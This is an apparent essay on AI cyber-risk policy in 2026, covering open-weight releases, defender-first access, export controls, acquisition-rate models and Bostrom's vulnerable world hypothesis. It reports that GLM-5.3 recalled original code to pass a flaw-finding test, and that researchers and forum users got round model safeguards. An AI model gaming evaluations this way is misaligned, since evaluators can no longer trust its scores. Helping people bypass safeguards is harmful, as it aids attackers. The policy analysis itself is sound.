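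Hackers on Russian-language forums were soon discussing how easily they could get round GLM-5.2's safeguards, Axios reported. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expected such models to help attackers privately find unknown flaws and run long romance and investment scams with little human supervision. But Jason Baker, a security consultant who follows these forums, told Axios that much of the AI-made malicious software researchers had seen so far wasn't very good, because attackers' skill had not caught up with their ambitions. Libya had the same problem with its centrifuges, although learning to use a chatbot should take much less time.

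GLM-5.3 followed in August. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai made it by training GLM-5.2 further, partly by having it practise hacking in controlled environments. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, which was higher than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Those two models still scored higher on a test of building exploits.

The CyberGym score may overstate GLM-5.3's ability to find new flaws. The security company Irregular planted flaws in publicly available code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code. It could then compare the original with the altered version, but this method wouldn't reveal a flaw that had been in the code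 all along. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, which is a reason to doubt many such scores, not just Z.ai's.

Irregular also had GLM-5.3 attempt thirteen simulated attacks based on real incidents. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, and refused none. It could repair its own programs and find another route when one failed. But it never completed the other ten, so it was far from a full solution for attackers.

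Z.ai presented the model as a tool for defenders. It gave selected security companies access in the two weeks before it published the weights. Axios reported Z.ai's claim that GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in Linux and other widely used software. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. According to Baptista and Chen, it argued that small security teams and volunteer programmers should have advanced defensive tools too, not just the customers of a few closed developers.

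This argument has some force, because volunteers who can't afford a large security team maintain a lot of important software. However, Z.ai could have scanned their code without publishing the weights. The case for publishing them depends on defenders who need to run the model themselves, for instance because they can't send confidential data to another company. As Fasano and colleagues concluded in September, the release significantly increased what malicious users could do, even though defenders could benefit too.

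### What people predicted

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. It warned that such capabilities would soon spread and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Three days later the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained the model. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz predicted "chaos", because attackers would be able to choose among unknown flaws in nearly all software.

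On 28 April, Chmura (2026) made a narrower prediction in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that attackers would probably make more use of known, unpatched flaws over the next few months. This is easier to check than a prediction of a "disaster", which has no agreed size, because it specifies a type of attack and a period.

In early autumn the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the more alarming predictions had been wrong. He considered GLM-5.3 about as capable as Mythos Preview, and more than a month after its weights became public he saw little sign that much had changed. He wrote that even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". In his view, there would have been more incidents, but they would have looked like an acceleration of existing trends rather than a new kind of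 danger.

Lambert was right to check the warnings against events, but the comparison has three weaknesses.

First, defenders had been preparing for over four months when GLM-5.3 was released in August. Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing's members had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Releasing Mythos publicly in April would have given attackers the same ability before anyone had fixed those flaws. If August went well, that may be partly because Mythos was not public in April.

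Second, GLM-5.3 may not have been as good as Mythos Preview. If Epoch's lag of six to seven months is measured back from August, GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of January or February, before the jump in April. If the lag is measured back from October, the two models could be about equal.

Third, a month or so is not long. Attackers need time to learn a new tool, choose targets and break in, and victims may take months to notice.

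### October 2026

A few weeks after Lambert made this argument, software companies disclosed a series of very serious flaws, and people began to speak of "Black October". A precursor in September was a flaw in GitLab, which many programming teams use to store their code. The flaw let attackers read files on the server without logging in, and *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) reports that they were using it a day after it became public. *CISA warns hackers are exploiting this max severity GitLab flaw* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gave government departments three days to install a patch.

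On 12 October GitLab released fixes for 24 more flaws. One scored 10 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, according to Smith's *GitLab Fixes CVSS 10 Flaw in CI/CD Regex Engine* (2026). By 22 October GitLab had patched a second flaw with the same score, and eSecurity Planet's *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update* (2026) warned that the earlier fixes were not enough. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) reported that the second flaw affected versions going back twelve years.

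The GitLab cases show how much defence depends on getting a fix to users. GitLab's own website was already running the patched code on 12 October, but customers who ran the system on their own servers had to update it themselves, which could be harder than it looked. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) reports that the volunteers behind Alpine Linux, an operating system, upgraded GitLab but didn't realise that the flaw remained in another component, Ruby. They rebuilt the whole server after somebody tried to break in.

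The most disruptive case was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. In *Is this the new cyber normal?*, a software developer's account of that week, Silcock (2026) explains that two security teams working for defenders found the flaws independently, using closed models from OpenAI and Google. AI made it practical to exploit one flaw that an audit had found in 2024. The PHP project had left that flaw alone because it had more urgent problems and nobody could see how to turn it into an attack.

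The PHP project had planned to release its fixes on 22 October. After details of the flaws leaked, it announced an emergency release for the 21st, but attackers were using the flaws before the fixes appeared. The PHP Foundation blamed one security company for leaking a video of the exploit and another for publishing fixes six hours early. Many website owners shut down their servers while they waited. Silcock lists Wikimedia, the art site DeviantArt and parts of the British government among those affected, and cites an estimate that the flaws affected more than 70% of the internet. He adds that some people consider the danger exaggerated, because AI-written exploits often rely on unrealistic assumptions about the target.

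These events are poor evidence against open-weight models in particular. Defenders found the PHP flaws with closed models, and the harm came from a botched disclosure and the speed of the attackers, who may or may not have used AI. We can't tell from the severity of the GitLab flaws how anyone found them. The October events do show that giving powerful tools to defenders first can cause trouble if they find flaws faster than they can quietly fix them.

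### Lambert's second thoughts

Lambert (2026) returned to the subject at the end of the month in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stands by his argument but says he is nervous about it and is not a security expert. He expects companies to be forced into an expensive change in how they work with software, and he now doubts that "fine" is the right word for that. He also thinks he should have defined "fine" and given more credit to the people in AI safety who had reasonably predicted a period of instability.

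Lambert still thinks some of the language in April was exaggerated. Of the three warnings, he finds Mowshowitz's the most reasonable. He says the chaos has so far affected only people who run large digital services. He cites a Wall Street Journal report that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain, and takes this as a sign that the system is working. The strain could equally be a sign that the system is near its limit, since tired specialists respond more slowly to the next attack.

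Lambert also notes that anyone using GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits would still have to get victims to visit a malicious website. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report spending around $100,000 trying to get the model to produce similar exploits for Google's Chrome browser, without success. They warn that a better model might succeed and make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

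Lambert had expressed some doubt even in an earlier Interconnects post, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He admitted that a Mythos-level open-weight model was a "more nuanced" case than previous scares, which had been about more hypothetical dangers such as biological weapons.

### Flaws, attacks and harm

A flaw does no harm until somebody exploits it, and many attacks do little damage, so the number of flaws found is a poor measure of danger, though people on both sides of this debate often use it as one. Suppose researchers report 100 flaws one year, and attackers exploit 20 of them before a fix is ready. The next year, with better tools, researchers report 1,000, and attackers exploit 30 before a fix is ready. The number of reported flaws has grown tenfold, but the number exploited before a fix is ready has grown by only half. Owners who install the fixes may well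 be safer than before.

The evidence is clearest on finding flaws. Glasswing's 10,000 and Z.ai's 2,400 are the developers' own counts, but even if they are too high, AI is plainly helping defenders find many flaws. This helps only if somebody writes the fixes and users install them. Lambert says the number of reported flaws is rising exponentially and expects it to take a long time to level off.

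There is less evidence of a change in attacks. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, wrote in mid-September that attackers were certainly using AI to improve fraudulent emails, copy websites and carry out parts of some attacks, but he had not seen them use more *zero-days*, flaws that have no patch yet. He thinks this is because most criminals want easy money and can still get it from flaws that are years old. If so, h is small for these criminals, for the same reason that master keys added little for luggage thieves. h could grow if owners finally patched the old flaws, or if AI became good enough to do the whole job.

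More ambitious attackers may be different. In August researchers at the security company Dream reported that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. That single attack doesn't show how often such attacks happen or how much the agents added. The September attack on GitLab and the October attacks on PHP fit Chmura's prediction that attackers would get faster, but a few well-known cases can't show that the total number of attacks has risen.

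Harm is the hardest to measure. On 8 October, Stewart (2026) announced new data in *The Epoch Brief* about whether AI's growing hacking ability was affecting people's lives. The announcement included a link that describes cyber incidents as "flat since Fable 5", a model from that summer. This supports Lambert's first argument better than his own impression did. But the data came out before the worst of October, and the number of incidents can stay flat while they become more severe.

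Soon afterwards, at the end of October, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance stopped withdrawals because it suspected that hackers had stolen billions. Lambert mentions the case but gives it little weight, because thefts from cryptocurrency companies were common long before AI could help with them. To attribute the loss to AI, investigators would have to show that the thieves used it and could not have succeeded without it.

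Defensive measures caused some of October's harm. A website owner who shut down a server for a day because of PHP2Shell lost a day's business even if no one tried to attack it. Such losses should be counted, although they are usually smaller and easier to recover from than a theft of data.

Evidence of defensive use is also mostly anecdotal. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack on it that involved OpenAI's models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. The Next Web quotes a critic, Papadatos, who replied that this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics within a week.

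They may both be right, but about different defenders. Hugging Face has engineers who can install a new model in the middle of an attack and interpret its output. A hospital may have a few overworked technicians and equipment it cannot switch off. The same model could raise d a lot for Hugging Face but hardly at all for the hospital, and attackers can choose which of the two to attack.

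## When does restricting access delay the right people?

An understaffed hospital needs a head start with a tool that a ransomware gang could also use. Restricting access to the tool can provide one, but only if it delays the gang for longer than the hospital. A restriction that the gang can get round but the hospital can't makes things worse.

### The options

Developers and governments can control who uses an AI model in several ways, and they often combine them:

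| Option | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The company runs the model and customers send it requests | The company can refuse honest users or cut them off |
| Vetted users | Only people the company has checked get the most dangerous abilities | Somebody has to decide who qualifies |
| Defender-first window | Selected defenders get the model before the public | It helps only if they finish their work in time |
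| Delayed release of weights | The developer publishes the weights some time after announcing the model | The delay may be too short to matter |
| Export control | A government forbids the company to supply certain countries or foreign nationals | Foreign defenders lose access along with foreign adversaries |
| Open release | Anyone can download the weights at once | The developer can neither monitor the model nor take it back |

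The biggest change comes when a model's weights become public. The developer can then no longer update safety filters, close accounts or shut the model down, as Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, therefore advises developers to set lower thresholds for dangerous capabilities in open-weight models than in hosted ones. It suggests that developers often need to decide how to release a model rather than whether to, and gives Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as an example. Security companies tested that model first. Z.ai then widened hosted access before publishing the weights. Z.ai is not an impartial judge of this approach, and the planned delay was only two weeks.

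Other delays have varied widely. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it in 2019. In July 2026, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after opening hosted access. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run the model, so a small hospital could download it but probably couldn't run it.

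### The Mythos models, April to October 2026

Anthropic's Mythos models went through four of these arrangements in less than three months. The first, the defender-first window for Claude Mythos Preview, began on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It said it had no plans to make this model generally available, but hoped to release equally capable ones once it had better safeguards.

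The selection left out at least one obvious candidate, the US cybersecurity agency CISA. It got full access only about two months after the launch, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, but a weaker model answered if classifiers flagged a request as related to hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model without the hacking safeguards, and only Glasswing's members could use it. The split let Anthropic sell most of the model's abilities while reserving the riskiest for people it had vetted.

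Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would have to switch off both versions for every customer.

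The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers almost no additional capability. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the models it tested, so others can check its results.

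A senior government official gave a different account, blaming the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Egan, a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, describes the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

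Security leaders soon asked the government to lift the controls, arguing that the limits put defenders at a disadvantage (iTnews, *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*). Their objection is sound in principle, because an attacker who already had Kimi K2.7 could still use it for anything it did as well as Fable 5.

In practice, however, defenders probably lost less than it seems. The order didn't cover Mythos Preview, which Glasswing's members had been using since April and which Anthropic considered about as good as Mythos 5 for most purposes. Other defenders lost Fable 5, but its classifiers had already been blocking much of their security work.

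On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls this a "fragile truce". Many Glasswing members, American and foreign, were still waiting for Mythos 5. Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

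Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

In October Anthropic expanded its vetting programme for security professionals, who can now apply for one of three levels of access. Glasswing's members, the small group of defenders chosen for a head start, are moving into the same scheme, which is permanent.

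### What the head start achieved

Glasswing helped two kinds of defender, with very different results. Large companies could search their own code and fix the flaws they found. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times the usual number of patches.

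Open-source software was harder, because volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and by 22 May the model had found 6,202 flaws that it estimated to be serious. Human reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 to be real and 1,094 to be serious. Writing the reports and fixes took much longer than finding the flaws, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

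| Date | Flaws counted | Reported to maintainers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Serious only | 530 | 75 |
| Early June | All | 1,596 | 97 |
| About September | All | About 2,500 | 202 or 421 |

The June figures are from Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and the last row is from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Garrity works for a company that sells information about software flaws. He found 202 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger but 421 on its dashboard, and could not reconcile the two. By then Anthropic had more than 26,000 findings and had told maintainers about only a tenth of them. Even 421 fixes would be less than 2% of the findings.

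Many of the flaws were also less serious than they first appeared. Of those that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% as serious. If Glasswing's partners relied on the model's ratings, their total of more than 10,000 serious flaws is probably too high as well.

Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic has good reason to withhold them, since publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. But the secrecy also makes it hard for anyone else to judge the project, just as the DES designers' secrecy made it hard for outsiders to judge their cipher.

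The project may have prevented a lot of harm even though it led to few fixes. One of the repaired flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices, and could have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. Fixing it may have prevented more harm than fixing a hundred minor flaws. Nobody has estimated how many attacks the project prevented, and an estimate would have to account for flaws that other people would have found anyway. Garrity counted 18 that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them.

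It is also unclear how well the restriction kept other people out. According to a headline on the technology site VKTR, an unauthorised group reportedly gained access to Anthropic's "most dangerous AI" days after its launch. If so, at least one group got past the restriction before most defenders had fixed anything.

### Who would get it anyway?

Commey's model compares how long different groups would have to wait if a developer withheld a capability. Each group might get an equally useful substitute by stealing the weights, distilling the model, building its own or downloading a foreign competitor's. The calculation has four steps:

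1. Divide the people affected into sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals; opportunists, who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get; and defenders spread across many organisations.
2. Give each group an acquisition rate, λ, which measures how quickly it tends to find a substitute. The average wait is 1/λ. Commey's main example uses 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait about 1.05 and 1.43 years on average.
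3. Calculate the chance that a group has found a substitute after t years, which is 1 − e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718.
4. Subtract that chance from 1. The remainder, e^(−λt), is how much an immediate open release adds, because everyone would then have the capability for certain.

For sophisticated adversaries after one year, e^(−0.95) is 0.39. Without release, they would have had a 61% chance of getting the capability by then, so release adds 39 percentage points. For defenders, e^(−0.70) is 0.50, so release adds 50 points. Opportunists have almost no other way to get the capability, so λ is close to zero and release adds nearly 100 points.

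| Time since the decision | Release adds for sophisticated adversaries | Release adds for defenders | Release adds for opportunists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 79% | 84% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 year | 39% | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| 3 years | 6% | 12% | Nearly 100% |

With these rates, withholding the model leaves defenders further behind the adversaries who worry governments most. It also keeps the model from many people who could do nothing comparable without it. Whether release helps adversaries or defenders more depends entirely on which group is faster. If adversaries had a rate of 0.2 and defenders 1.5, release would add 82% for the adversaries after a year and only 22% for the defenders.

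These percentages aren't enough to decide whether to release the model, because the same capability may do more harm in one group's hands than it prevents in another's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that full access would let defenders prevent 100 units of harm, and would let sophisticated adversaries do 80 and opportunists 30. Released weights can't be recalled, which adds another 5 units of harm. After one year, release prevents 0.50 × 100 = 50 units. It adds 0.39 × 80 ≈ 31 from sophisticated adversaries, 30 from opportunists and the 5 for the weights, for a total of 66, so the developer should withhold the model. If opportunists would do only 10 units of harm, the total falls to 46 and the developer should release it.

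Even safeguards that users can remove reduce the net harm of release here. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries will remove them but that many opportunists won't manage to or won't bother. In the main example, safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13% less useful to defenders. In the case where opportunists would do 30 units of harm, safeguards cut that to 11 and reduce the defenders' benefit from 50 to 43. Release still does net harm, but about 4 units instead of 16.

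Zhang's work suggests three groups are too few. Developers rarely specify which adversary they have in mind when they test a model. Zhang proposes describing each adversary by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and patience. A patient state agency and a gang that needs money this month might both count as sophisticated, but they would have very different acquisition rates.

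### The chance that a head start works

In Commey's model, a defender-first window succeeds if the selected defenders have their protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer releases the model to the public. Let μ be the rate at which defenders finish, λ the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and τ the length of the window in years.

Defenders and adversaries are in a race that ends as soon as one of them finishes. The chance that somebody finishes before the window closes is 1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ). Whenever that happens, the chance that it was the defenders is their share of the combined speed, μ/(μ + λ). The chance of success is therefore

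μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In Commey's main example, μ is 2.5 a year, so defenders take about five months on average, and λ is 0.95. With a one-year window, the defenders' share of the combined rate is 2.5/3.45 = 0.72, and the chance that somebody finishes within the year is 0.97. Their product is 0.70, so the window works 70% of the time.

Slower defenders or faster adversaries change the result a great deal:

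| Length of window | Main example (μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95) | Slower defenders (μ = 0.5, λ = 0.95) | Slower defenders, faster adversaries (μ = 0.5, λ = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9% | 2% | 2% |
| 4 months | 50% | 13% | 9% |
| 1 year | 70% | 26% | 11% |
| No end date | 72% | 34% | 11% |

A two-week window, like GLM-5.3's, would rarely be long enough, even with the fast defenders of the main example. But lengthening the window has little effect once adversaries are likely to have a substitute. In the right-hand column, making a one-year window permanent adds almost nothing, and the developer would do better to help defenders install fixes faster. Commey recommends ending a window when certain results are reached, such as a number of tested patches and protected systems, rather than on a set date.

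Glasswing's record fits the middle column better for volunteer projects and the left column better for companies such as Mozilla. The comparison is loose because nobody has measured either rate. The formula also treats protection as all or nothing, but defenders fix flaws one at a time, so even an unsuccessful window may leave many systems safer.

### Why each policy can come out best

Commey compares four policies: permanent controlled access, a defender-first window followed by public release, immediate open weights with safeguards, and immediate open weights with almost no safeguards. For each policy, Commey adds up the benefits and harms over time, giving less weight to later ones. In the main example, a defender-first window of about 1.7 years does best, open weights with safeguards are a close second, and open weights with almost none come last. Commey warns against treating 1.7 years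 as a recommendation, since the model allowed no window longer than two years.

Changing the assumptions can make any of the four win:

- If there is very little opportunistic misuse, safeguards mostly get in honest users' way, so open weights with almost no safeguards come out best.
- If there is a moderate amount, it is better to release the weights with safeguards, especially if adversaries would soon have a substitute anyway.
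- If there is more, a window can delay some of the harm and still give defenders broad access eventually.
- If misuse would be severe and adversaries are slow to find substitutes, permanent control is best.

Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards did best in 44% of them, the window in 31%, controlled access in 18% and open weights with almost no safeguards in 7%. These percentages depend on which combinations the model includes, so they are not the chances that each policy is right. When Commey allowed a wider range of values, controlled access did best in 32% of combinations and open weights with safeguards in 33%.

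The model also simplifies several things that matter in practice. It assumes each group's acquisition rate stays constant and groups find substitutes independently, but one leak could supply everybody on the same day. It also assumes a group has either an adequate substitute or nothing, so a slightly worse AI model doesn't count. Selected defenders are assumed never to leak the restricted AI model, and in the main example everyone can use open weights as soon as they appear. The numbers for benefits and harms are illustrations rather than measurements.

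It is most useful as a list of questions to answer. Someone who says that withholding a model "buys time" should be able to say who would have to wait, for how long, and what defenders would do in the meantime.

### Prevent, delay or adapt

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for preventing the spread of the most dangerous AI capabilities, much as governments try to do with nuclear weapons. They want governments to track advanced AI chips, companies to protect their models' weights from theft, and developers to build in safeguards against misuse. Their main concern is that a small group could use a capable AI to kill a very large number of people. If one such group is enough to cause that harm, widespread access is dangerous no matter how many users are responsible.

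The case for restricting access is strongest for groups like Aum Shinrikyo, which have money and bad intentions but could not train a leading model themselves. In Commey's terms, their acquisition rate is low unless somebody else publishes the weights, so restriction delays them for a long time. The case is weaker for a state that already has a comparable model, because withholding another one deprives defenders of a tool without slowing the state. Chip controls could slow the training of future substitutes, but as Commey points out, they cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model it has already trained.

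Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, rejects prevention as a long-term strategy. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argues that the cost of reaching a given level of AI capability keeps falling, so keeping that capability from all dangerous people would require increasingly intrusive controls. She prefers to treat the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer" in which society can prepare. On this view, a restriction is worthwhile if it gives people time to do so.

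The measured lag in hacking ability, about four to seven months, is a buffer of this kind. It was long enough for Mozilla to fix hundreds of flaws but far too short for many open-source projects. A similar lag would be too short to develop a new vaccine and give it to everyone, so adaptation is a less convincing answer to biological threats unless governments start adapting before the capability exists.

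In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that policymakers should reject nonproliferation and concentrate on resilience, a society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it. They say that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that well-funded organisations can afford to train them. They also argue that a policy that depends on keeping AI scarce will leave people unprepared if somebody leaks a model or trains a new one.

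Most of what they recommend would help whether or not developers restrict their models. They want early-warning systems, better defences, protection for whistleblowers and researchers, and incentives for defenders to use AI. They also argue that the usual precautions against bioterrorism, such as limiting access to dangerous materials, work equally well whether a terrorist gets advice from a website or from an AI. A lock on a laboratory door does work equally well in both cases, but it would have to withstand more attempts if AI helped more people get as far as the door.

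Narayanan and Kapoor concede that encouraging open models could make a superintelligent system harder to contain, although it spreads power if AI remains an ordinary tool. They recommend supporting openness cautiously and being ready to change course. They also doubt that anyone can put meaningful probabilities on AI catastrophes, which is a fair criticism of anyone who trusts the results of Commey's formulas when the inputs are guesses.

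The three positions are easier to combine than the disagreements between them suggest. A government could keep dangerous biological abilities out of open-weight models for as long as possible, give defenders a few months' head start with hacking tools, and pay for better hospital security in either case. The positions conflict most over measures such as licences and bans on open weights, which make prevention more effective but leave fewer people in control of the technology.

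### Who controls the restriction?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limiting powerful AI to a few companies reduces competition and creates single points of failure. If thousands of businesses depend on one model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can use it against all of them. Restricting access also means that only the companies' own researchers can study the most advanced models in depth, including for safety.

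The June order showed that access to a model can have a single point of failure, because a letter from one government led Anthropic to switch the model off for users worldwide. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Glasswing raises a similar problem on the company's side, because Anthropic decided which software was important and which defenders would get access first.

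Companies also have commercial reasons to restrict access. Commey notes that controlled access protects a developer's subscription income and keeps customers dependent on the developer, whether or not it improves security. A developer may therefore restrict its models more than is good for everyone else. But open release can also be selfish, if it undercuts a competitor or makes the developer's model the standard while other people are harmed by misuse.

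People who depend on a hosted model can prepare for losing access to it. Hugging Face, for example, could fall back on GLM-5.2 when commercial models refused to help. Commey suggests that hospitals, power companies and other critical services keep a vetted model on their own machines or arrange emergency access with a provider in advance.

For many American companies, the available fallback is a Chinese model. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* describes a November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees. The report names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor as users of Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap, capable and easy to adapt. The chairs consider this use a security risk and warn that removing the models later could take years. They recommend barring the models from federal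 contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and developing better American open-weight models.

Unlike the other restrictions, this ban would limit what American organisations may use and would not delay attackers, because criminals and foreign governments would keep every copy they have. The ban might still be worthwhile if a Chinese model had hidden weaknesses or if China could exploit American companies' dependence on it. But it could take a useful tool from the people who protect power stations and government networks. The best American open-weight model is still well behind the best Chinese one, so for now those defenders would have to use a weaker model or rely on a company that can switch its model off.

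## Should some problems be left unsolved, or solved in a different order?

Licences, vetting and head starts work only if a dangerous capability depends on something that people can guard, such as an AI model's weights or a stock of plutonium. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers inventions that anyone could make from ordinary materials and asks what it would take to survive one.

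### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, though MacKenzie and Spinardi would make a partial exception for weapons that depend on tacit knowledge. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, and Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than careful policy.

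His main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need materials that are very hard to produce. But suppose that anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If the government had closed the physics departments, the dismissed students would have tried to guess the reason. If it had banned glass, pieces would still have been everywhere. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what happens would then have destroyed one city after another.

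Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, the police cannot reliably stop small groups from committing crimes, and no institution can reliably make governments cooperate. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

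Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | Example | Who causes the devastation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Easy nukes" | A few people who want mass destruction and now have the means |
| 2a | "Safe first strike": whichever nuclear power attacks first escapes retaliation | Governments that fear the other side will attack first |
| 2b | "Worse global warming": emissions heat the planet several times more than they really do | Huge numbers of people who each do a little damage for ordinary reasons |
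| 0 | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet | Well-meaning people who have missed a hidden danger |

Only Type 1 requires people who set out to destroy. The more damage each use does, the harder the technology can be to make and still fit this type. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, but if the same team could make a disease that killed billions, a single success would be catastrophic.

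Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### From ten holders to a million

The formula from Herd's scenario, in which many people hold an AGI, works for any dangerous technology. For n holders, each with a yearly chance p of using it catastrophically, the chance of at least one catastrophic use in a year is

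1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p is one in a million, so almost everybody is harmless. With ten holders, the annual chance of a catastrophe is about 0.00001, or one every 100,000 years on average. With a million holders, the annual chance is about 0.63.

| Holders | Chance of at least one catastrophic use in a year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 63% |
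| 1,000,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

The holders are no worse in the last row than in the first. There are just more of them.

The formula assumes that one holder's behaviour reveals nothing about another's, which is unlikely. For example, nobody may know how hard the technology is to use. Suppose p is equally likely to be one in 100 million, because the technology is harder to use than it looks, or about two in a million, because it isn't. The average is still about one in a million. But with a million holders, the chance of a catastrophe is about 44% within a year instead of 63%, and about 55% within ten years instead of nearly 100%. The chances are lower because if the technology is hard to use, it is hard for everyone, so extra holders add little risk.

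Other links between holders increase the risk. Bostrom expects the first attack to give other people the idea, so attacks might come in clusters. People who go to the trouble of obtaining a weapon are also more likely than average to want to use it. The formula is good evidence that a tiny risk from each holder can add up to a large collective risk, but not that catastrophe is certain.

### Policing everyone

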